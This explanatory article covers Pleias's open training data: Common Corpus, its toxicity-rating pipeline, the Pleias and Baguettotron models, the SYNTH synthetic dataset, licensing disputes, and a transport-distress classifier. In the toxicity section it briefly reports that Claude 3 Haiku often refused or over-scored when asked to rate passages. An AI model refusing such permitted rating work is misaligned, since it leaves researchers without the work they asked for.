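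Personal data is mainly a problem in recent documents. To detect it, Pleias used Presidio, a Microsoft tool, which at first found phone numbers in only 55 to 60 per cent of the texts that contained them. Custom search patterns raised this to 85 per cent. Pleias replaces the details it finds with realistic invented ones, so that a model still learns what a phone number looks like.

### Old prejudices

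The last check is for hateful or violent content. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024), which Langlais co-wrote, explained why existing filters did not suit old books. A classifier made for web text flagged passages for capital letters and for words such as "army" and "fear". Lists of banned words were no better. In one set of historical newspapers, "bitch" always meant a female dog or other animal. Such crude filtering would also discard usable text, which is scarce in a public-domain corpus. But developers who publish a model's weights can't control how people use it, so they have a stronger reason to deal with harmful content in the training data.

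The team scored texts from 0 to 3 on five scales. Four covered bias over race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability, and the fifth covered violence. People rated 15 passages, and the team used these ratings to adjust the instructions for Llama 3.1, which then rated two million passages in nine languages. They had also tried Claude 3 Haiku, which often refused or gave scores that were too high, and GPT-3.5, which tended to score too low. They trained a small classifier, Celadon, on Llama's ratings. It processes 100,000 passages in five minutes, while Llama takes nearly three and a half hours.

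If a text's scores add up to 3 or less, it stays as it is, unless all 3 points come from a single scale. In that case, or if the total is 4 to 6, a language model adds a content warning that explains what is wrong with the text. If the total is 7 or more, the model rewrites the text in a similar style without the offensive content. The report from Stockholm might get a point for violence because of the armed garrison, and would stay unchanged.

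Celadon's accuracy for bias over disability is 98.5 per cent, but such bias is so rare that a classifier could do nearly as well by always answering 0. On a measure that corrects for this, Celadon scores between 70 and 75 per cent on every scale. These figures measure only its agreement with Llama, which also produced the test ratings. People rated just 15 passages, too few to tell how well either model matches human judgement. Arnett and colleagues say they could not afford more annotators. Although Common Corpus was built as open training data, its makers used Llama, whose training texts are unpublished, to produce the toxicity ratings and as the base for the larger version of OCRonos.

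### The models

In December 2024 Pleias released Pleias 1.0, three models with 350 million, 1.2 billion and 3 billion parameters, trained only on Common Corpus. It titled the announcement "They Said It Couldn't Be Done", in reply to OpenAI's statement that tools like ChatGPT were impossible without copyrighted material. Training the 1.2-billion-parameter model emitted about four tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

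The paper appeared as a preprint in June 2025 and was published in 2026 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026). The conference version compares the two smaller sizes with Google's Gemma 3, the older multilingual models XGLM and BLOOM, and OLMo, an American model with published training data. One of its tests, MultiBLiMP, checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

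| Language | Pleias 350M | Best baseline of similar size | Pleias 1.2B | Best baseline of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 99.4% | 98.4% (BLOOM) | 99.3% | 98.9% (Gemma 3) |
| English | 98.1% | 97.9% (Gemma 3) | 98.3% | 98.7% (Gemma 3) |
| German | 96.7% | 96.1% (XGLM) | 97.7% | 98.1% (Gemma 3) |
| Latin | 87.4% | 65.1% (Gemma 3) | 92.5% | 73.0% (Gemma 3) |
| Finnish | 73.6% | 94.7% (XGLM) | 80.9% | 93.5% (XGLM) |
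| Hindi | 85.4% | 97.5% (XGLM) | 91.6% | 97.7% (XGLM) |

These results fit Langlais's claim that a model's abilities come from its corpus. Common Corpus has 36 billion tokens of Latin, 4 billion of Finnish and less than half a billion of Hindi. In the major European languages, training on open data barely lowered the models' scores on this test. But the test measures grammar, and a model can master grammar without knowing much or reasoning well.

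In 2025 Pleias derived two models, Pleias-RAG-350M and Pleias-RAG-1B, for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a set of documents and the model answers from the results, citing its sources. They beat other models of under four billion parameters on HotPotQA and 2wiki, which test the ability to combine facts from several documents, and were competitive with some models of seven or eight billion. According to GENCI, they run on Raspberry Pi 4 computers as legal assistants for people who help victims of sexual violence in Ukraine and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Pleias trained them partly on several million synthetic examples, an early use of a method that Langlais soon adopted more widely.

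### Reuse by others

Other developers have mostly used parts of Common Corpus. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center used French-PD as the main French source for Salamandra, a series of models with up to 40 billion parameters. The French model Lucie used the heritage texts and some administrative ones. Nvidia used the OCR corrections to train and test NeKo, which corrects errors in transcribed text, and Anthropic used the corpus in experiments on the inner workings of its models. GENCI also names Apertus among the projects that used it. The YouTube transcripts led to two further datasets, one of 43,000 videos and one of about a million hours of speech. By October 2025, people had downloaded Common Corpus more than 700,000 times. Downloads are weak evidence of use, but the named projects show that it became a standard source, especially for French.

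### Objections

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, welcomed the first release in *Why datasets built on public domain might not be enough for AI* but worried about its political effect. It argued that datasets limited to the public domain could never match the size of proprietary ones. If legislators took Common Corpus as evidence that AI can do without copyrighted text, they might tighten the law, and only large companies would be able to buy licences or go to court. Langlais shared the concern about large companies but concluded that free text would weaken their advantage.

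He conceded to Euronews that outdated language and different ethics in old texts are a problem, but said that public-domain works were only one part of the open content available, and that administrative documents and open-access science would bring the corpus up to date. The later releases support his claim. They do not address the point about legislation, and his own publicity increased that risk.

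The most detailed criticism came from Tilman Bayer, a Wikipedia contributor, in Clayoquot and Bayer's *Wikipedia's political bias*, a June 2025 research column in *The Signpost*, Wikipedia's community newspaper. Bayer found thousands of entries whose licence field read only "Various open licenses", and others that omitted the licence version. He had reported this more than six months earlier, and Pleias had told him that a correction was planned. The original November 2024 announcement had also called the corpus "copyright-free", although open licences apply only to text that is under copyright.

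His main objection was about the conditions of those licences. Wikipedia's licence requires reusers to credit the authors and to publish adapted versions under the same terms (share-alike). Pleias released its models under the Apache licence, which has no share-alike rule, and models cannot identify which editors contributed to a given answer. Two earlier projects, KL3M and SILO, had left Wikipedia out for such reasons. The Wikimedia Foundation had told KL3M's developers that a general notice to customers would not be enough.

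Langlais dismissed these complaints on social media as "kinda absurd", writing that developers had trained on Wikipedia for a decade and that Pleias had official support from Wikimedia Enterprise. Bayer replied that the individual contributors own the copyright. He is right, and the Foundation's support can't replace their permission. Lawyers at Creative Commons and elsewhere think that American fair use or the European text-mining exception often makes training lawful, whatever the licence requires. But Pleias would then be relying on the same defences as the companies it criticises, which is why Clayoquot and Bayer use the word "hypocrisy".

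The criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to most of the corpus. Public-domain texts make up 57 per cent of the tokens and carry no copyright conditions. Texts labelled CC-By-SA, the share-alike licence, make up less than 4 per cent. Pleias could remove them without shrinking the corpus much, but it would lose Wikipedia.

Bayer also doubted that Pleias had shown copyrighted text to be unnecessary. The company's largest model had 3 billion parameters, while some other models had passed a trillion, and it had evaluated Pleias 1.0 on benchmarks of its own design. The later ICLR tests partly address the complaint about benchmarks. Langlais and his co-authors largely agree with him about size, writing that two trillion tokens are enough for models of limited size but that larger ones will need significantly more.

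## Turn to synthetic training data, 2025 to 2026

During 2025, Langlais shifted his focus from collecting open text to using models to write new training material from a small amount of it. Before that, he had made a commercial argument for training models at all.

### "The Model is the Product"

In March 2025 Langlais published the essay *The Model is the Product* as Alexander Doria. Many AI start-ups were then selling "wrappers", applications that pass a customer's request to a model owned by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Langlais predicted that the model makers would take over this business. He thought that making general models bigger was becoming uneconomical, because OpenAI could not offer its huge GPT-4.5 at an affordable price. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at a task, was working better than expected. The cost of running models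 was also collapsing. He wrote that after the Chinese company DeepSeek's efficiency gains, the available chips could supply everyone on Earth with 10,000 tokens a day. He argued that there was no demand for that many, so model makers could no longer live on selling tokens.

His main example was OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI had trained a new model to search, click and scroll by itself, while he believed competitors had mostly written software around an existing model. He argued that both the difficult work and the profit were moving from deployment to training. In his view, wrapper companies faced a choice of "training or being trained on", because they were doing market research for the model makers for free. Langlais complained that investors still treated training as a waste of money. He named Pleias among the few small companies that did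 it, so he was also arguing for his own funding.

He expected small expert teams to train models for the rule-based software that still runs much of the economy. *Into the digital wilderness and beyond LLMs*, a New Savanna blog post from 18 March 2025, welcomed the idea but argued that such teams would also have to understand how language models work internally.

The premise about scaling has held up worst, since general-purpose models kept improving quickly through 2026. The forecast about specialised training has done better. *Specialized AI Is Getting Easier to Build*, an article in the newsletter Gradient Flow, counted more than 25 start-ups working on reinforcement fine-tuning, in which an open model practises a task and learns from its successes and failures, but noted that the algorithm is rarely the whole product. Langlais had also quoted Naveen Rao of the data company Databricks,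 who expected closed model makers to stop selling access to their models for use in other companies' software within two or three years. That deadline has not passed, but Pleias's 2026 papers relied on Google's Gemini to produce training examples.

### "Most people don't care"

On 10 December 2025, Langlais gave a talk on open data at the Commons AI event. Common Corpus had succeeded by the usual measures, but in *Rethinking AI infrastructure after the synthetic turn*, Langlais (2025) summed up the response to open training data as "Most people don't care (even regulators)".

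He thought the law favoured secrecy. Closed laboratories avoid trouble because nobody can see what they train on, while researchers who publish a dataset risk a lawsuit or having to remove it. Europe's exceptions for text and data mining cover the use of texts but not their release. He said most fully open models therefore depended on Hugging Face being hosted in the United States, where fair use applies. He also told companies deploying models that they were fully liable for them under current legislation, although they could not be sure that a model would never reproduce copyrighted text. They also could not be sure that its alignment, the behaviour its makers had trained into it, fitted their own regulations and norms, which he called the "DeepSeek" problem.

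He argued that synthetic data gives people new reasons to be open. Models learn some skills badly from web text. For instance, models that interpret images often fail to read clocks because most available pictures of clocks come from product descriptions. Developers can generate exercises for such skills in any quantity, so the size of the original source matters less than its accuracy, documentation and links to other sources. Open collections are often strong in all three. He pointed to WebSailor, a search model that the Chinese company Alibaba trained on tasks built from Wikidata.

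This is a good argument for maintaining open sources, but a weaker one for publishing what companies make from them. A laboratory can generate exercises from Wikidata and keep them private. Langlais's later paper on SYNTH acknowledges that the leading laboratories do not publish their synthetic datasets.

### How SYNTH turns an article into training data

Pleias released its synthetic dataset, SYNTH, on 10 November 2025. *It's All Training*, a September 2026 paper with Langlais as a contact author, describes it most fully. The source texts, or seeds, include 58,698 Wikipedia articles. About 50,000 come from a list of "vital articles", the topics that Wikipedia's editors think every encyclopaedia should cover. Pleias added other articles on law, medicine and chemistry, along with 3,727 pages from Wikibooks, mostly on cooking.

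One of the seeds is the article on the Roman general Scipio Africanus, used here as an example with invented questions. Pleias first splits the article into passages. It uses every section of the 10,000 most important articles but only the introductions of the other vital ones. For each passage, a program makes 100 random draws of instructions, which set the question's type, difficulty, language and style, the kind of reader who asks it, and whether it has a proper answer. One draw might produce the simple question "When did Scipio Africanus live?" and another a comparison with Hannibal, in French, for an expert. Pleias had found that a single large model, even with changing prompts, kept producing a narrow range of phrasings.

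Search software then finds the most similar passage elsewhere in the seeds, perhaps one on the Second Punic War. A second model receives the question and both passages, and writes reasoning and an answer as if it had not been given the answer. In this example, the answer would be 236 to 183 BCE. The reasoning uses shorthand symbols, such as a filled circle for a certain claim and an empty one for an uncertain claim. The training example contains the question, the reasoning and the answer but not the passages, so a model trained on it has to memorise the dates.

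In a fifth of the rows, the right response is a refusal, a correction or a hedge. Half of these rows contain what Pleias calls negative questions, and the rest contain absurd or ambiguous ones. If someone asks how Scipio defeated Napoleon, for example, the answer has to correct the premise. Without such rows, a model would learn to answer every question confidently.

Pleias obtained the examples used to train these two models for their tasks from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed Google model. It called Gemini 81,264 times for all of SYNTH's tasks, then ran its own smaller models at scale, which was cheaper.

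Other parts of SYNTH teach arithmetic, editing and answering from sources. The creative exercises, partly inspired by the French literary group Oulipo, include texts without the letter "e". SYNTH contains almost 80 billion tokens, and about a fifth of it is not in English. According to Langlais, Pleias accidentally lost the data and had to start again, and it generated about half of the dataset in three days.

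### What the models learned

Developers usually pre-train a model on raw text and then teach it to follow instructions. SYNTH consists of questions and answers, so Pleias trained its models in a single stage. It released Monad and the first Baguettotron alongside the dataset, and the paper added two larger models.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Stated facts that Wikipedia supports |
|---|---|---|---|
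| Monad | 56 million | 180 billion | 16.3% |
| Baguettotron-350M | 321 million | 200 billion | 32.4% |
| Baguettotron-600M | 594 million | 158 billion | 41.7% |
| Baguettotron-MoE | 13.2 billion, about 1 billion active at a time | 50 billion | 46.3% |

For the last column, Pleias asked each model about 500 subjects from the seed articles. Another model broke the answers into single claims, such as "Scipio Africanus was a Roman general", and checked them against Wikipedia. Many of the claims it did not confirm were impossible to verify from the article, and not necessarily false. Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, which is similar in size to Baguettotron-600M, scored 31.6 per cent, and Microsoft's much larger Phi-4-mini scored 29.5.

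The Pleias models had been trained on exactly these subjects, so Pleias also ran a test on 600 of Wikipedia's "good articles" from outside the seeds. Baguettotron-MoE declined to answer for 67 per cent of them, compared with 20 per cent of the seed subjects. When it did answer, 62 per cent of its checkable claims were correct, down from 82 per cent. OLMoE, a web-trained model with as many active parameters, declined only 7 per cent and was right 81 per cent of the time.

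The most informative experiment compared three models of 600 million parameters with the same design and number of training steps, one trained on SYNTH, one on English Wikipedia, and one on educational PDFs from the web. The Wikipedia and PDF models could not produce valid multiple-choice answers, so Pleias gave both some extra training on conversations and exam questions.

| Training data | 22 multiple-choice tests | 8 open-ended tests |
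|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | 42.2% | 24.3% |
| English Wikipedia | 26.1% | 10.2% |
| Educational PDFs | 25.1% | 13.5% |

The model trained on SYNTH leads the other two by 16 to 17 points on multiple choice and 11 to 14 on open questions. Guessing among four options scores 25 per cent, so the other two models had learned almost nothing that the multiple-choice tests could detect. This is strong evidence that the form of the data matters, because the Wikipedia model was trained on about 17 times as much of the encyclopaedia as SYNTH's seeds cover. It doesn't show that 58,000 articles are enough to make a capable model, since SYNTH also contains what Gemini and the other generators had learned from much larger collections.

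The comparison also leaves out the processor time used to generate SYNTH. When the paper adds a quarter of that time, because four models share the dataset, the SYNTH model's total is 2,379 hours, compared with about 945 and 1,019 for the others. That total still excludes the calls to Gemini.

Pleias also removed the reasoning from SYNTH and trained the 600-million-parameter model again. Multiple-choice accuracy barely changed, at 41.8 per cent, and open-ended accuracy fell to 22.0 per cent. The losses were mostly on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions (9.1 points), and on questions about nuclear science (10 points). Recall of facts stayed about the same. Pleias had presented training for reasoning as the central idea when it announced SYNTH (2025). The reasoning helps on some tests, but most of SYNTH's lead must come from its questions and answers.

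The Pleias models perform respectably against other developers' models. They trail Qwen3-0.6B by 4.7 points on multiple choice and 0.7 on open questions, although Qwen3-0.6B trained on about 36 trillion tokens, nearly 230 times as many as Baguettotron-600M. They fall well behind on tests that reward broad knowledge from the web, such as ARC-Challenge (school science) and GeoBench. *It's All Training* calls the seed articles a "hard ceiling" on what the models can know. It also acknowledges that the selection of these articles reflects the interests of English-speaking Wikipedia contributors. Langlais calls language models cultural models, and by that standard this is a real loss compared with Common Corpus.

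### Does SYNTH keep the standard of Common Corpus?

Common Corpus lists a source and a licence for each document. In its announcement, Pleias described an equivalent standard for SYNTH. It would attribute every seed text and every model that generated data, and it relied on models whose owners did not restrict their output, naming Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-OSS as suitable. In late 2024, Pleias had made a similar statement in *They Said It Couldn’t Be Done* about an earlier batch of synthetic text.

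SYNTH meets the standard for seeds, since anyone can trace its facts about Scipio to a Wikipedia article with a known licence. It does not clearly meet the standard for models. Pleias built the question writer on Gemma 3, which Google distributes under its own terms of use rather than an ordinary open licence, and trained it on Gemini's output. Google has not published either model's training texts, so outsiders cannot check what copyrighted material influenced them. Pleias had similarly used Llama to rate the texts in Common Corpus, but people had written most of those texts, whereas models wrote nearly all of SYNTH.

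Langlais had answered this kind of objection in his December talk. He argued that copyright protects original expression, and that text from a well-designed pipeline has no author and is therefore in the public domain by default. He may be right about who owns the new text, but his argument does not settle whether an answer copies too much from its source, or whether a contract with the generator's owner limits what Pleias may do. The paper says only that Pleias complied with all the licences.

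The licence raises a further problem, because Pleias released SYNTH under Creative Commons Attribution, which lacks the share-alike condition of Wikipedia's licence. This is allowed if SYNTH only restates facts in new words. If its answers are adaptations of Wikipedia's text, Bayer's objection to the models trained on Common Corpus also applies to SYNTH. If the text is in the public domain, there is no copyright to license.

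Pleias has not released the code that generated the data or trained the models. The European Open Source AI Index found that Baguettotron's data and weights were available but its training code was not.

Langlais and his co-authors wrote in *It's All Training* that they had not discussed harm to society in detail because the models were small and had limited abilities. They considered special safeguards against misuse unnecessary for the same reason, and because the seeds came from encyclopaedic sources. This argument is reasonable for models of this size, but it would not justify openly releasing the larger, more general models they hope to build with the same method.

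### Distress on the Paris transport network

SYNTH's method also works for specialised subjects. Pleias generated 460 million tokens from telecommunications standards and Wikipedia articles, and fine-tuning on them raised Baguettotron-600M's accuracy on a telecoms test from 41.6 to 56.7 per cent.

Pleias took on a more practical problem in *Model in Distress* (2026), a paper written with a laboratory at RATP, the Paris transport operator. RATP wanted to find tweets from passengers in distress so that staff could respond quickly. The team had more than 30 million tweets about French public transport from 2012 to 2025, but few showed distress, and many contained personal information. Twitter had also changed its access conditions, which made recent tweets hard to compare with older ones. Langlais had run into the same problem at opsci.

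Gemini 3 Pro labelled about 3,000 real tweets and wrote out reasoning for the labels. The team used these examples to fine-tune four Gemma models, which produced 1.74 million synthetic tweets. It discarded 14,429 that were too close to real ones, combined the rest with SYNTH, and trained a 600-million-parameter model. For the test, people gave about ten judgements on each of 2,000 real tweets.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Distress tweets found |
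|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias, reasoning in French | 600 million | 79.5% | 73.7% |
| Pleias, reasoning in English | 600 million | 78.0% | 71.9% |
| CamemBERTv2, trained on the synthetic tweets | 110 million | 79.3% | 74.3% |
| Mistral 3 Large | 675 billion | 78.5% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not published | 72.2% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not published | 71.5% | 69.5% |

A small model did as well as or better than much larger ones, none of which had been trained specifically for the task. CamemBERTv2, a French text classifier that does not write out its reasoning, did as well as the small model with less than a fifth of its parameters. The synthetic tweets therefore seem to account for most of the result. The team defends having the model write out its reasoning because staff can check why it flagged a message before they send an emergency crew or evacuate a train in a tunnel.

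*Model in Distress* says that the method protects privacy because it exposes no sensitive data. That is true of the dataset the team shared, but a Google model had already processed thousands of real tweets. The team concedes that the method may be unsuitable for private material unless the first model runs locally.

### Outside use and recent work

Other developers have begun to use SYNTH, sometimes mixed with other data. In *Nautile-370M*, Chenebaux (2026) trained a model of 371 million parameters on 250 billion tokens from SYNTH and 350 billion from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. After reinforcement learning and further training on its own correct answers, the model solved 33.4 per cent of the school mathematics problems in a standard test. Chenebaux did not train a version without SYNTH, so SYNTH's contribution is unknown. Adding web text might fill the gaps in the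 knowledge SYNTH provides, and Langlais and his co-authors list mixing synthetic and web text as a subject for future work.

By early 2026 Langlais expected synthetic training to absorb the separate stages of making a model. In *Synthetic Pretraining*, a post on his blog Vintage Data, he wrote that "data is compute", because generating text now took a significant part of the computing budget. Public institutions have paid for much of Pleias's computing. The September paper credits French and European supercomputers and SPRIN-D, the German innovation agency.

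Langlais was still working at Pleias that month. According to State of Open Con, the company has also developed offline assistants for health workers and teachers in West Africa. In April 2026 Pleias and the GSMA, the mobile operators' association, released CommonLingua, a program that identifies which language a text is in. According to GSMA (2026), it covers 334 languages, 61 of them African, and outperforms systems up to 300 times its size. It is meant to help developers find large amounts of African-language text, which SYNTH cannot supply because its seeds are in English and its languages are mostly European.
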